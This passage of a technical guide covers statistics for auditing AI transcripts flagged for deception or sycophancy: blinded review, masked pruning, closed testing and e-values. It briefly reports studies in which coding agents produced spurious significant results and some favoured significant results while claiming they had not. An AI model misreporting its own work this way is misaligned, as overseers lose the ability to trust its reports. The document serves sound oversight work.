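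Real analysts aren't ideal reasoners either, so extra information can make their conclusions worse. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven language models simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis after seeing the estimated effect, and then chose which analysis to report. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, compared with the 5% expected from a valid 95% confidence interval. Their first analyses, chosen before seeing any results, gave 7.5%. The models used some of the information they gained to pick results that looked significant by chance.

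### Blind and unblinded review

Reviewers can easily adopt the verdicts of the scanner they are supposed to be checking. The guide by Dubois and colleagues therefore recommends hiding the scanner's output and the researchers' expected results from human raters. It also advises researchers who validate their own scanners to randomise the order of the transcripts.

Mohl and colleagues, whose study shares two authors with that guide, followed this advice for only one of their two datasets. Their reviewers graded 770 development transcripts without using the scanners, but could see what the scanners had written about the 742 test transcripts. The scanners found some flaws that reviewers would have struggled to identify without help. However, showing reviewers the scanners' output makes the test results harder to trust, because a reviewer may too readily accept a fluent explanation of why a transcript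 is flawed.

The published figures are at least consistent with such an effect. For seven of the eight combinations of flaw and scanner model, reviewers upheld a higher share of flags on the test set than on the development set. For unclear answer formats, for example, they upheld 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags on the development set and 31% on the test set. The researchers had tuned the scanners on the development set, so one would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, because the two sets contained different benchmarks with different rates of flaws, and some figures depend on only about ten confirmed cases.

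A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others didn't. Those who saw the suggestions often adopted them, and this significantly changed the distribution of labels. Grading the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their answers. The models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, and the task was subjective. Judging whether a reply is deceptive is often subjective too, and a newer model's more persuasive explanations could plausibly have a larger effect.

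If every transcript in the sample was flagged, reviewers know what the scanner concluded even when its explanation is hidden. Auditors can solve this by mixing in transcripts that the scanner passed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a blinded review of this kind, in which clinicians labelled 600 conversations between users and a mental-health chatbot. A judge model had flagged 11 of them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the clinicians upheld 6. They found no such signs in the other 589, which a review of flagged cases alone could not have shown. Five false flags out of 11 are compatible with a false share anywhere from 17% to 77%, so an audit would need to include many more flagged transcripts.

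Auditors can keep most of the benefit of the scanner's help by having reviewers record a verdict before they see it, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did before seeing the model's answer. In an audit, these first verdicts would give a fair estimate of the share of flags that are false, and second verdicts, made with the scanner's help, would catch failures the reviewers had overlooked. A large gap between the two would also show that the scanner strongly influences the reviewers.

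### What auditors may see

The custodian can safely show side information during masked pruning if it gives no clue to the hidden side of a null flag. The seed instruction and the topic usually qualify because they existed before the model ran. Anything the tested runs produced is suspect, even if it looks harmless. For example, if a model writes longer replies when it lies, its average reply length suggests how many of the 20 runs contain lies.

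For flags about single transcripts, auditors can check doubtful information on the benign set. They rank each benign transcript against the others to get its p-value, then test whether a program can use the information to guess which p-values are above 0.5. If the program is right about half the time, the information is probably safe. If no null flag's hidden side can be guessed with more than 55% accuracy, ρ is 0.45, and a 10% target rises only to about 11% for STAR and 12% for AdaPT.

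Auditors may also read the transcripts of struck flags, if those transcripts are independent of the evidence behind the remaining flags. For example, an auditor might find that the judge keeps flagging sarcasm as deception, and then strike the remaining flags whose seed instructions specify a sarcastic character. But if one transcript raised flags for both deception and sycophancy, the auditor must not read it until both flags have been struck.

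To read about the remaining flags, auditors need transcripts that aren't used to calculate the p-values. They can set aside half of the runs for reading, or order new runs of the same scenarios, while the custodian calculates the p-values from the other runs only. If a null flag's true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, the transcripts they read give no information about its hidden p-value. If the true rate is lower, the transcripts suggest that the hidden p-value is large, which only makes the estimate more cautious. The runs must be independent, because if a model gives nearly the same reply every time, auditors can infer the hidden runs from the visible ones. For flags about single transcripts, auditors who want to read the full text can use the method of Gui and colleagues instead.

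Summaries need the same protection as transcripts. A scanner's explanation, a confidence score or a colleague's remark that a case "looks fine" can reveal the hidden side. Detailed statistics can too. Suppose the custodian sorted 1,000 null flags into 500 pairs and reported STAR's estimate for each pair. About 125 pairs would have no p-value above 0.5. An auditor who kept only those would have 250 false flags and an overall estimate of 2/251, or 0.8%. The theorem allows the custodian to report the total for the whole remaining list, but not separate totals for small groups within it.

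Timing matters too, because analysts often read a sample of transcripts before they build a scanner. Suppose an analyst in the running example has already read the transcripts behind 40 null flags, 1% of all the flags, and keeps the 20 with small p-values because they look like failures. Adding these 20 to the final list of 329 raises the actual false share from 9% to 14%, but STAR's estimate is 30/350, still below the 10% target. The analyst should remove those 40 flags before pruning starts, or let somebody else do the pruning.

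An access log helps outsiders check that the auditors followed such rules. It should record when the auditors finalized the rubric and the p-values, what the custodian released and when, and which transcripts each person opened. A log can't record what colleagues tell each other, so preferably, people who didn't build the scanners should do the pruning.

He and colleagues propose a timing rule, Lock Before Reveal, that lets analysts see all the data eventually. The analyst divides the data into batches and must fix the analysis of each batch before seeing its results. Those results count toward the final estimate exactly once, under the fixed analysis, and the analyst may then use them to improve the analysis of later batches. They prove that this keeps the estimated effect of a treatment unbiased in a randomised experiment. In their tests with no true effect, the rule reduced the false positive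 rate from 11.1% to 6.8%, similar to the rate for analyses chosen before seeing any data. It also gave confidence intervals 17% to 19% narrower than using separate batches for searching and estimating.

Auditors could adopt the same rule by fixing their rubric before each batch of transcripts arrives, then scoring the batch with it before reading any of the transcripts. This would prevent them from fitting the rubric to the transcripts it scores. But the theorem by He and colleagues doesn't cover the false discovery rate of a list of flags, so the auditors would still need a correction suited to evidence that arrives in stages.

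### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent is in some ways easier to keep blind than a person. Auditors can start a fresh copy that has never seen the transcripts, limit its access to what the custodian releases, and record everything it reads. But those limits have to be enforced. Dubois and colleagues note that logs can contain scores from earlier analyses, so an agent with access to the log folder might come across the hidden p-values or the scores behind them.

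Telling an agent to ignore what it has seen is not a substitute for withholding the evidence. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated datasets with no real effects and asked each for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they considered. In a test on real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Other agents favoured significant results while claiming that they had not. An agent's account of how it pruned a list is therefore poor evidence that it followed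 the rules.

Unlike a person, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value an agent reports. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and measure how often it picks the same analysis, both overall and when the result looks at least as strong as the original. The second rate divided by the first, λ, measures how much the results influenced the choice. If the agent picks the analysis in 25% of all subsamples and 60% of those with a result at least as strong, λ is 2.4. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ, so 0.03 becomes 0.072. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%.

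The correction requires a prompt that nobody adjusted after seeing the data and an agent whose choices become stable as the dataset grows. It applies to the p-value of a reported analysis and doesn't by itself control the false discovery rate of a shortlist. It also takes many repeated runs, which could be expensive if the agent has to read thousands of transcripts each time. Human reviewers can't forget what they have read and start over, so those who want to read everything themselves need either new data or a bound that holds for every shortlist they might choose.

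## Error bounds that hold for any shortlist

In the methods above, auditors choose an error rate, such as 10%, and a procedure determines which flags they may report. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) reverses these roles. The auditors read whatever they like and choose any shortlist for any reason, and the procedure returns an upper limit on the number of false alarms in it. With 95% confidence, the limits for all possible shortlists are correct at once. The auditors can therefore compare hundreds of shortlists and report the one they prefer, whereas an FDR guarantee no longer applies once they pick out part of the list.

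*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) presents the same guarantee as a minimum number of real findings in each set. If a shortlist of 50 flags has a limit of 8 false alarms, at least 42 are real.

### Closed testing

The limits come from closed testing, a method that Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976 to control the family-wise error rate. It tests groups of flags as well as single flags. The null hypothesis for a group is that every flag in it is null, so rejecting the group means that at least one of its flags is real. The procedure has four steps:

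1. Form every possible group of flags, from single flags up to the whole list.
2. Test each group at the 5% level, using a kind of test chosen in advance.
3. Reject a group only if its own test rejects it and the tests of all larger groups that contain it reject them too.
4. For any shortlist, find the largest group inside it that step 3 did not reject. The size of that group is the limit on false alarms.

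The group that contains all the null flags and nothing else has a true null hypothesis, so its test rejects it in at most 5% of audits. In the other audits, step 3 can't reject any group made up only of null flags, because the group of all null flags contains it and wasn't rejected. If a shortlist has eight null flags, those eight form a group that step 3 didn't reject, so the limit is at least 8. The same argument covers every other shortlist, and all the limits hold whenever that one test is correct, so auditors can look at as many shortlists as they want.

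### Four flags worked by hand

The Simes test is a common choice for the groups. It uses the same limits as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so it rejects a group of k flags if, for some i, the ith smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05 / k. Suppose flags A, B, C and D have p-values of 0.026, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.40.

| Group | Simes limits | Result of closed testing |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | Rejected, since the third p-value (0.033) is below 0.0375 |
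| ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | All rejected, since the second p-value is never above 0.033 |
| AB, AC, BC | 0.025, 0.05 | All rejected, since both p-values are below 0.05 |
| AD, BD, CD | 0.025, 0.05 | None rejected |
| A, B, C | 0.05 | None rejected: each passes its own test, but AD, BD and CD do not |
| D | 0.05 | Not rejected |

If the auditor picks A, B and C, the largest surviving group in that shortlist is a single flag, so at most one of the three is false. If the auditor keeps all four flags, the pair AD survives, so at most two are false. If the auditor picks only A and B, at most one is false.

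The auditor can thus be confident that at least two of A, B and C are real but cannot confirm any one of them. A Bonferroni correction would confirm none of the flags here, because no p-value is below 0.0125. Some other group tests give what statisticians call consonant procedures, in which every rejected group contains at least one flag that is also rejected individually. As *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) notes, auditors then need only the individual rejections, because the limit for a shortlist is the number of flags on it that the procedure did not confirm individually. This limit is simple to calculate, but auditors can no longer learn that a group contains real flags when they cannot confirm any of them individually, as they could with A, B and C.

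### Shortcuts for thousands of flags

Four flags form 15 groups, but 4,000 flags form 2^4000 − 1 groups, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Goeman and Solari estimate that testing every group becomes impractical at around 20 to 30 flags.

Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, found an exact shortcut for the Simes test. It works because, among groups of the same size, the one with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject, so a computer can ignore most of the others. It first finds h, the size of the largest group on the full list that closed testing does not reject. The minimum number of real flags on a shortlist is then the highest value of

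1 − u + number of shortlisted flags with p-values of at most u × 0.05 / h

for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the length of the shortlist. In the example with four flags, h is 2. For the shortlist ABC, setting u to 2 gives a cut-off of 0.05, which all three flags meet, so at least 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 are real. This matches the result by hand. Most of the work is sorting the p-values, which takes a computer almost no time for 4,000 flags.

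The choice of group test affects which shortlists get useful limits. Goeman and Solari describe 16 suspected side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. Benjamini–Hochberg reported none of them. A researcher might still notice that diarrhoea, nausea and stomatitis (an inflamed mouth) all concern the digestive tract and have fairly small p-values (0.04, 0.04 and 0.08). Closed testing with Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values in a group, shows with 95% confidence that at least one of those three side effects is real, and that at least five of the ten with the smallest p-values are. Fisher's test is good at detecting many weak signals together, but it requires independent p-values, and Goeman and Solari concede that this assumption is disputable for side effects.

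### From an FDR procedure to limits for every list

Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, start from the FDR procedures themselves. Benjamini–Hochberg estimates the number of false alarms below a cut-off p as n × p, where n is the number of flags tested. Katsevich and Ramdas prove that a moderate increase in this estimate turns it into a limit that holds for every cut-off at once. With confidence 1 − δ, the number of false alarms among flags with p-values up to p is at most

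c × (1 + n × p), where c = ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ln(1/δ))

The limit is rounded down to a whole number. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and c is about 2.163. The theorem assumes that the p-values of null flags are valid and independent, and its proof covers δ up to 0.31.

In the running example, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target selected about 350 flags, with p-values up to 0.0088. The limit is 2.163 × (1 + 4,000 × 0.0088) = 78.3, so the auditors can be 95% confident that at most 78 of them (22%) are false. The true number is about 32, or 9%, but the limit is too loose for the auditors to be 95% confident that the false share is below 10%.

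Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) extend these limits to hand-picked shortlists in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*. Auditors choose a p-value cut-off, apply its limit to the shortlisted flags below it, and count every shortlisted flag above it as false. They can try every cut-off and keep the lowest total. This helps slightly even with the list of 350, lowering the limit from 78 to about 74. At a cut-off of 0.004 the limit is 36, and about 38 flags on the list have higher p-values.

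The next table applies this to several shortlists, including three different choices of 50 flags.

| Shortlist | Flags | Limit on false alarms | Limit as a share | False alarms in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg list | 352 | 74 | 21% | 32 |
| All with p up to 0.004 | 314 | 36 | 11% | 14 |
| All with p up to 0.00074 | 263 | 8 | 3% | 3 |
| 50 picks, all with p up to 0.00074 | 50 | 8 | 16% | 3 at most |
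| 50 picks, 37 of them with p up to 0.00074 | 50 | 21 | 42% | about 5 |
| 50 picks with p from 0.00074 to 0.004 | 50 | 36 | 72% | about 11 |

So auditors who want 95% confidence that no more than 10% of their list is false would have to stop between 263 and 314 flags. For a hand-picked 50, the upper limit on the false share never gets as low as 10% in these examples. It is highest when the auditors choose flags for their seriousness and pay little attention to the p-values, as they might for a report to management. Still, the 10% target on the full list gave no protection for such a selection.

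The limits also don't account for how accurately auditors read. Suppose a perfect reader strikes all 32 null flags from the list of 352. The remaining 320 are all real, but 20 of them have p-values above 0.004, so the limit is 36 + 20 = 56, or 18%. The formula uses only the p-values, which don't show whether the reader was right. Having reviewers check a random sample of the final list could show this.

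Katsevich and Ramdas also provide limits for masked pruning. The auditor builds the list outward from the most promising flag, seeing each full p-value only after adding the flag. With AdaPT's mask, the limit is 4.49 × (1 + A), where A is again the number of chosen flags with p-values above 0.5. For the AdaPT list in the running example, A was 32, so the limit is 148 of 352 flags, or 42%. Auditors who have stayed blind can use this limit to check a single audit, but here it is twice the limit from the ordinary p-values.

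### Why closed testing is hard to beat

In the paper that extends the limits to hand-picked lists, Goeman and colleagues prove that for any method that gives valid limits, some closed testing procedure gives limits at least as low for every shortlist. Auditors therefore have no reason to use anything other than closed testing for these limits. A method is admissible if no other method is always at least as good and sometimes better, so only closed testing procedures can be admissible. They also prove that a closed testing procedure is admissible if its group tests are admissible.

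They demonstrate this by improving the method of Katsevich and Ramdas. In one simulation, 200 of 1,000 hypotheses were real, with moderately strong evidence, and the shortlist was the 200 with the smallest p-values. With the original formula, the guaranteed minimum number of real findings on that shortlist averaged 41. Trying every cut-off raised this average to 72. Converting the method into a closed testing procedure raised it to 76, and sharpening the group tests raised it to 81. The last version is admissible and quick to compute, even for long lists.

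Two admissible methods can each give lower limits on different shortlists, so admissibility doesn't settle which group test to use. In simulations by Katsevich and Ramdas, closed testing with the Simes test gave the lowest limits for short lists, and their own formula gave the lowest for lists of intermediate length. Since c is above 2, their formula always allows for at least two false alarms. If the auditors pick 50 flags that all have p-values below 0.0000125, the Simes test confirms every one, but the formula still allows two to be false. The formula also can't confirm a single flag on its own, even one serious enough to stop a model's release.

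Auditors have to either choose one method before they see the p-values or run both at 97.5% confidence and use whichever limit is lower. The second option works because the chance that either set of limits is wrong is at most 5%. It raises the limits only slightly. At 97.5% confidence, c rises to 2.387 and the first limit for the list of 350 flags rises from 78 to 86.

### What auditors must fix before they read

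Auditors may choose a shortlist after reading everything, but they have to settle the rubric, the tolerated failure rate, the judge model and the test beforehand, because these determine the p-values. If a reviewer widens the rubric after reading the runs, as in the refund example, the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold.

The calculation must also include every flag that the auditors considered. Goeman and Solari require a finite list of hypotheses, written before the study begins. Suppose an auditor drops the 3,000 weakest flags first and calculates the limit for the same 352 flags with n = 1,000. The formula gives a limit of 2.163 × (1 + 8.8), or 21, although 32 of the flags are false.

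This is awkward for audits, because the most valuable result of reading is often a flag that nobody had thought of. Auditors could list many more possible failures in advance, but a longer list weakens the limits. If the audit had tested 48,000 flags instead of 4,000, the limit for the 263 flags with p-values up to 0.00074 would be 78 instead of 8. It is probably better to test a new pattern on new runs.

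### Flags that are wrong together

Closed testing doesn't require independent flags, but each group test must be valid for the kind of dependence these flags have. Goeman and colleagues (2017) point out that the Simes test needs the same assumption as Benjamini–Hochberg, which holds for independent p-values and some kinds of positive dependence.

The example of 72 groups of 50 copies, where masked pruning failed, also shows how much the choice of test matters. All 3,600 flags are null, and the flags in each group share one p-value. The formula of Katsevich and Ramdas fails whenever the smallest of the 72 p-values is below about 0.0061, because it then allows fewer than 50 false alarms when there are at least 50. This happens in more than a third of audits, instead of 5%. The Simes limits still fail in only 5%, because copying every flag 50 times multiplies both the ranks and the length of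 the list by 50, which leaves the test unchanged.

Milder correlation may do less harm. Katsevich and Ramdas simulated lists of 2,500 null hypotheses in which neighbouring test results were correlated, and their formula for sorted p-values still held for correlations from −0.7 to 0.6. But in an audit, a judge's quirk can affect hundreds of flags that aren't neighbours in any list.

If auditors don't know how their flags are related, they can use a stricter version of the Simes test that is valid under any dependence, but the limits are then much higher. When auditors compare two groups, such as an old and a new model, shuffling the group labels is often better. Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2018), in *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion*, shuffle the labels for all the hypotheses together, so that related results stay related. For each shuffle,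 they count how many p-values fall below each cut-off. They choose a curve that, for at least 90% of the shuffles, lies above the counts at every cut-off, and use it as the 90% confidence limit.

They tested whether the activity of 4,928 genes was associated with survival without metastasis in 295 cancer patients. The table gives each method's upper bound, at 90% confidence, on the share of findings that are false.

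| Method | 449 genes (p up to 0.001) | 775 genes (p up to 0.005) | 957 genes (p up to 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed testing, Simes | 10% | 28% | 41% |
| Closed testing, any dependence | 55% | 74% | 79% |
| Shuffling, first curve shape | 14% | 40% | 51% |
| Shuffling, adjusted curve shape | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The adjusted shape is less sensitive to the smallest p-values, so it loses some precision there but gains a great deal elsewhere. Hemerik and colleagues warn that analysts must choose the shape before looking at the data. They compared several shapes on this dataset themselves, so the figures in the last row may be slightly optimistic.

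In an audit, auditors would shuffle whole transcripts between the two models, keeping each transcript's scores together, so that deception and sycophancy flags from the same odd conversation move together. The method assumes that shuffling the model labels does not change the joint distribution of the null flags' scores. This is a stronger assumption than requiring the same of each null flag separately.

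Conformal p-values need separate treatment because they all depend on the same set of benign transcripts. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) use the fact that the joint distribution of null conformal p-values doesn't depend on the judge or the kind of data, provided that the benign and null transcripts are interchangeable and their scores have no ties. They can therefore simulate this distribution exactly with random numbers and find a curve that the null p-values rarely cross. The resulting bounds hold for every p-value cut-off at once. In experiments on detecting outliers and selecting drug candidates, these bounds were considerably lower than those from general-purpose inequalities.

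### What the extra confidence costs

When a team has to act on one list, a limit on the share of false flags in that list is more useful than the false discovery rate (FDR), which is an average over audits. Song and colleagues say that an FDR may be little comfort to someone who wants to know about their own data. Limits with 95% confidence can fail in 5% of audits, and auditors can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even if every flag is false in those audits, auditors who only report lists with a limit of 10% have an FDR of at most 14.5%.

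Requiring an error bound that holds for any shortlist makes the list shorter. Katsevich and Ramdas measured the reduction using genetic data from the UK Biobank, which covers half a million people. The original analysis looked for regions of the genome associated with various traits. It used artificial variables called knockoffs as controls and had an FDR target of 10%.

| Trait | FDR of at most 10% | At most 20% false, with 95% confidence | At most 10% false, with 95% confidence |
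|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,284 | 2,175 | 1,670 |
| Platelet count | 1,460 | 1,071 | 813 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 514 | 295 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 50 | 44 | 0 |

For height, which had thousands of discoveries, the stricter guarantee cut the list by half. For diabetes, it left nothing at the 10% limit, although 44 of the 50 regions remained at 20%. Audits of models that rarely fail will often resemble the diabetes data. Suppose only 40 of the 4,000 flags are real, with p-values distributed as before. Benjamini–Hochberg would report about 29 flags, 3 of them false, but the limit from Katsevich and Ramdas would be 8 false flags, or 28% of the list. An audit with even fewer real failures might get no useful limit.

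Part of this loss comes from choosing the shortlist after seeing the results. Goeman and Solari illustrate this with ten body measurements of 22 men. A standard algorithm picked four of the measurements as predictors of body mass, each with a p-value below 0.04. Closed testing on all ten could confirm only that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named those four in advance, it would have confirmed at least two. Auditors who already know which flags matter most should put those flags on a separate, shorter list before the audit starts.

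When a limit is too high to be useful, auditors will naturally want to run the weakest scenarios a few more times. They can't simply add the new runs and recalculate ordinary p-values, because those are valid only if the number of runs didn't depend on the results.

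## E-values and audits that keep collecting evidence

Auditors who want to keep running a scenario until the evidence is convincing need a measure that stays valid whenever they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* points out that anyone who recalculates a p-value after every observation will eventually reject the null hypothesis, even if it is true. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the flag is null, and large values count against the null hypothesis.

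### A bet against the null hypothesis

An auditor can get an e-value by betting. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model deceives users in no more than 10% of runs, and the auditor suspects that the true rate is closer to 30%. The auditor starts with $1 and stakes everything on each run. If the model deceives the user, the money is multiplied by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. If not, it is multiplied by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower rate, the auditor loses money on average.

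If the model deceives the user in 6 of 20 runs, the auditor ends with 3^6 × (7/9)^14 dollars, which is $21.60, so the e-value is 21.6. The e-value is a likelihood ratio, because the results are 21.6 times as probable at a rate of 30% as at 10%. With only three deceptions in 20 runs, the auditor would have 38 cents left.

A null flag has at most a 5% chance of an e-value of 20 or more, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, 1/e is a valid p-value. Here it is 0.046, which is much weaker evidence than the binomial p-value of 0.011 for the same runs. But the auditor can collect more runs and multiply their e-value by the first. If another 20 runs produce six more deceptions, the e-value becomes 21.6 × 21.6, or 467.

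The guess of 30% doesn't have to be right, because any rate above 10% gives a fair bet. With a poor guess, the auditor only wins less. The auditor can also change the odds between runs in response to earlier results, as long as he or she fixes each bet before seeing its run.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas use e-values to control the false discovery rate. Their procedure, e-BH, takes K flags and a target rate α, and reports the k flags with the largest e-values. It chooses the largest k for which all k of those e-values are at least K / (αk). With 4,000 flags and a 10% target, this threshold is 40,000 / k, so each flag in a list of 300 needs an e-value of at least about 133, and a flag reported alone needs at least 40,000.

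The proof is short. Suppose the auditors report R flags.

1. Every reported flag has an e-value of at least K / (αR), so 1/R is at most α / K times its e-value.
2. Each null flag on the list adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, which is therefore at most α / K times the sum of the e-values of all null flags.
3. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the false discovery rate is at most α.

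Averages add up in the same way whether the flags are independent or copies of one another, so correlated flags don't affect the guarantee. The shortlist also doesn't have to contain the largest e-values. However the auditors choose it, a shortlist of S flags is valid if every e-value on it is at least K / (αS). For example, they can read every transcript and use their own judgment to keep 50 flags out of 4,000, provided that each has an e-value of at least 800.

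Picking 50 flags from a valid list of 300 doesn't by itself produce another valid list, because the original list required e-values of only 133. Some increase in that requirement is unavoidable. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that if an FDR guarantee covers every subset of a reported list, the list must also control the family-wise error rate.

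P-values give a weaker guarantee under a similar rule. Suppose auditors pick any S flags whose p-values are all at most αS / K. Wang and Ramdas cite a theorem that limits the false discovery rate to α × (1 + ln(1/α)) under a condition that independent p-values meet. For a 10% target, that limit is 33%. To lower the limit to 10%, the auditors would need a target of about 2%.

The limit in step 2 is the same for every qualifying shortlist, so auditors can give different lists to different teams. They can also choose the target after seeing the e-values. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) show in *Bringing closure to FDR control* that the false discovery proportion divided by the chosen target still averages at most 1.

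### What still breaks the guarantee

Auditors can read everything before they choose a shortlist, but they can't use what they read to recalculate the e-values. Suppose they wait for the results of 20 runs and then choose the odds that give the largest e-value. For a scenario that fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 10%, the "e-value" then averages 5.3 instead of 1. Wang and Ramdas show that the bound on the false discovery rate grows in proportion to such errors, so if every null flag had this flaw, a 10% target would guarantee only a rate of at most 53%.

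Changing the rubric has a similar effect. In the refund example, auditors tolerate false claims in 2% of conversations, and the model makes them in 2 of 50 runs. A bet on a rate of 6% gives an e-value of 1.2. If a reviewer then counts two borderline cases as false claims, the e-value rises to 12.

A biased judge also makes bets unfair. In an earlier example, the tolerated failure rate was 10% and the true rate was 5%, but the judge's mistakes raised the judged rate to 14%. The three-to-one bet then gains about 9% per run on average, so the average e-value reaches 5.5 after 20 runs and keeps growing with more runs.

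Finally, K must count every flag the auditors considered. If they drop 3,000 of the 4,000 flags and calculate with K = 1,000, the 3,600 original null flags still count in step 2, and the limit becomes 36%. Auditors can leave room for later ideas by adding empty places to K at the start. With 200 empty places, each flag on a list of 300 needs an e-value of at least 140 instead of 133. When reading suggests a new flag, they can give it one of those places and calculate its e-value from new runs.

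### The cost in missed failures

E-BH often reports far fewer flags than Benjamini–Hochberg. The table shows roughly what each method would report with a 10% target in the earlier example of 4,000 scenarios with 20 runs each. In that example, the model deceives the user in 30% of runs in the 400 real scenarios and 10% of runs in the 3,600 null ones.

| Method | Flags reported | False alarms | Valid under any dependence |
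|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 165 | 8 | No |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 45 | Fewer than 1 | Yes |
| e-BH, three-to-one bet | 45 | Fewer than 1 | Yes |
| e-BH, same bet with boosting | 93 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| e-BH, all-or-nothing bet | 165 | 8 | Yes |

With the three-to-one bet, e-BH reports only scenarios with nine or more deceptions. Its actual false discovery rate is under 1%, so most of the 10% that the auditors were willing to accept goes unused.

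Boosting recovers some of this. Even a list of all 4,000 flags would need e-values of at least 10, so a flag with a smaller e-value can never make the list. In the three-to-one bet, results with five or fewer deceptions give e-values below 10, but at a true rate of 10% they make up 42% of the average e-value. Auditors can set those e-values to zero and multiply the rest by 1 / 0.58, or 1.71, without raising the average above 1. Scenarios with eight deceptions then qualify, which doubles the list. Wang and Ramdas report that boosting factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings. To use boosting, auditors must know the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis, which in this example requires a fixed number of independent runs.

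An all-or-nothing e-value can do better still. The auditors choose a p-value threshold t in advance, and a flag's e-value is 1/t if its p-value is t or less and zero otherwise. At the tolerated rate, the probability of seven or more deceptions in 20 runs is 0.0024, so a scenario that meets this cutoff gets an e-value of 419. About 165 scenarios meet it, and e-BH reports them all because a list that long requires e-values of only 242. But the auditors have to guess a good threshold. With a cutoff of six or more deceptions, 274 scenarios would have e-values of 89, but e-BH would require 146 and so would report nothing.

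This kind of bet suits auditors who already know how long their shortlist will be. If they plan to report 50 flags, they can set t to 1/800, or 0.00125, then read everything and pick any 50 flags with p-values that low. On average, at most five null flags out of 4,000 pass that threshold, so even if the auditors choose every one of them, on average at most a tenth of the shortlist is false. With 20 runs per scenario, only results with eight or more deceptions pass, which leaves about 91 of the 400 real flags available.

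The same bet works for flags about single transcripts, which auditors can't rerun. It requires at least 799 transcripts confirmed as benign, because with fewer, no conformal p-value can be as low as 0.00125. Wang and Ramdas give a more gradual conversion, e = 1/√p − 1, as an example. It reaches 800 only when p is 1/801² or less, so even the most suspicious flag would require about 640,000 benign transcripts.

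### Closed and boosted versions of e-BH

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas introduced closed e-BH, which reports at least as many flags as e-BH without further assumptions. For every possible group of flags, it calculates what share of the shortlist would be false if exactly those flags were null. It requires each group's average e-value to be at least that share divided by α.

Suppose there are three flags with e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and the target is 5%. Ordinary e-BH reports two, because a list of three would need at least 20 each. Closed e-BH reports all three:

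- If one flag is null, a third of the list is false, so each e-value must be at least 6.7. The smallest is 11.
- If two are null, each pair must average at least 13.3. The lowest average is 25.
- If all three are null, they must average at least 20. They average 36.7.

The gain varies, and in the example with 20 runs per scenario, closed e-BH would add nothing to the 45 flags from the three-to-one bet. Xu, Solari and colleagues derive a closed version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction in the same way. They report that, with a 10% target, it raised the number of discoveries from 225 to 275 among 4,289 hypotheses, from 779 to 866 among 4,919, and from 743 to 799 among 7,128. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) extends the approach to ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg under positive dependence.

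Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, increase the power of e-BH by using information about how the e-values depend on one another. For each flag, their method simulates the whole set of e-values as if that flag were null, then calculates how far the flag's threshold can fall while keeping its e-value valid. They prove that the method never makes fewer discoveries than e-BH.

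They tested this on 100 correlated hypotheses, 10 of them real, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. Ordinary e-BH had an actual rate close to zero and found far fewer real effects than Benjamini–Hochberg. The boosted version made up most of the difference. It helped most when the bets were designed for too small an effect, where ordinary e-BH found almost nothing even when the real effects were large.

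Auditors could rarely use this method on a whole evaluation, because they would need to know how a judge's quirks link thousands of flags. They also can't use the boosted e-values to prune to a much shorter list, because those values are only just large enough for a list at least as long as the one e-BH would have reported.

### Adding runs and looking again

The running total of a bet is called an e-process. Its average under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the auditors stop, even if they look at the total to decide when to stop. They can therefore do more runs where the evidence is promising but incomplete.

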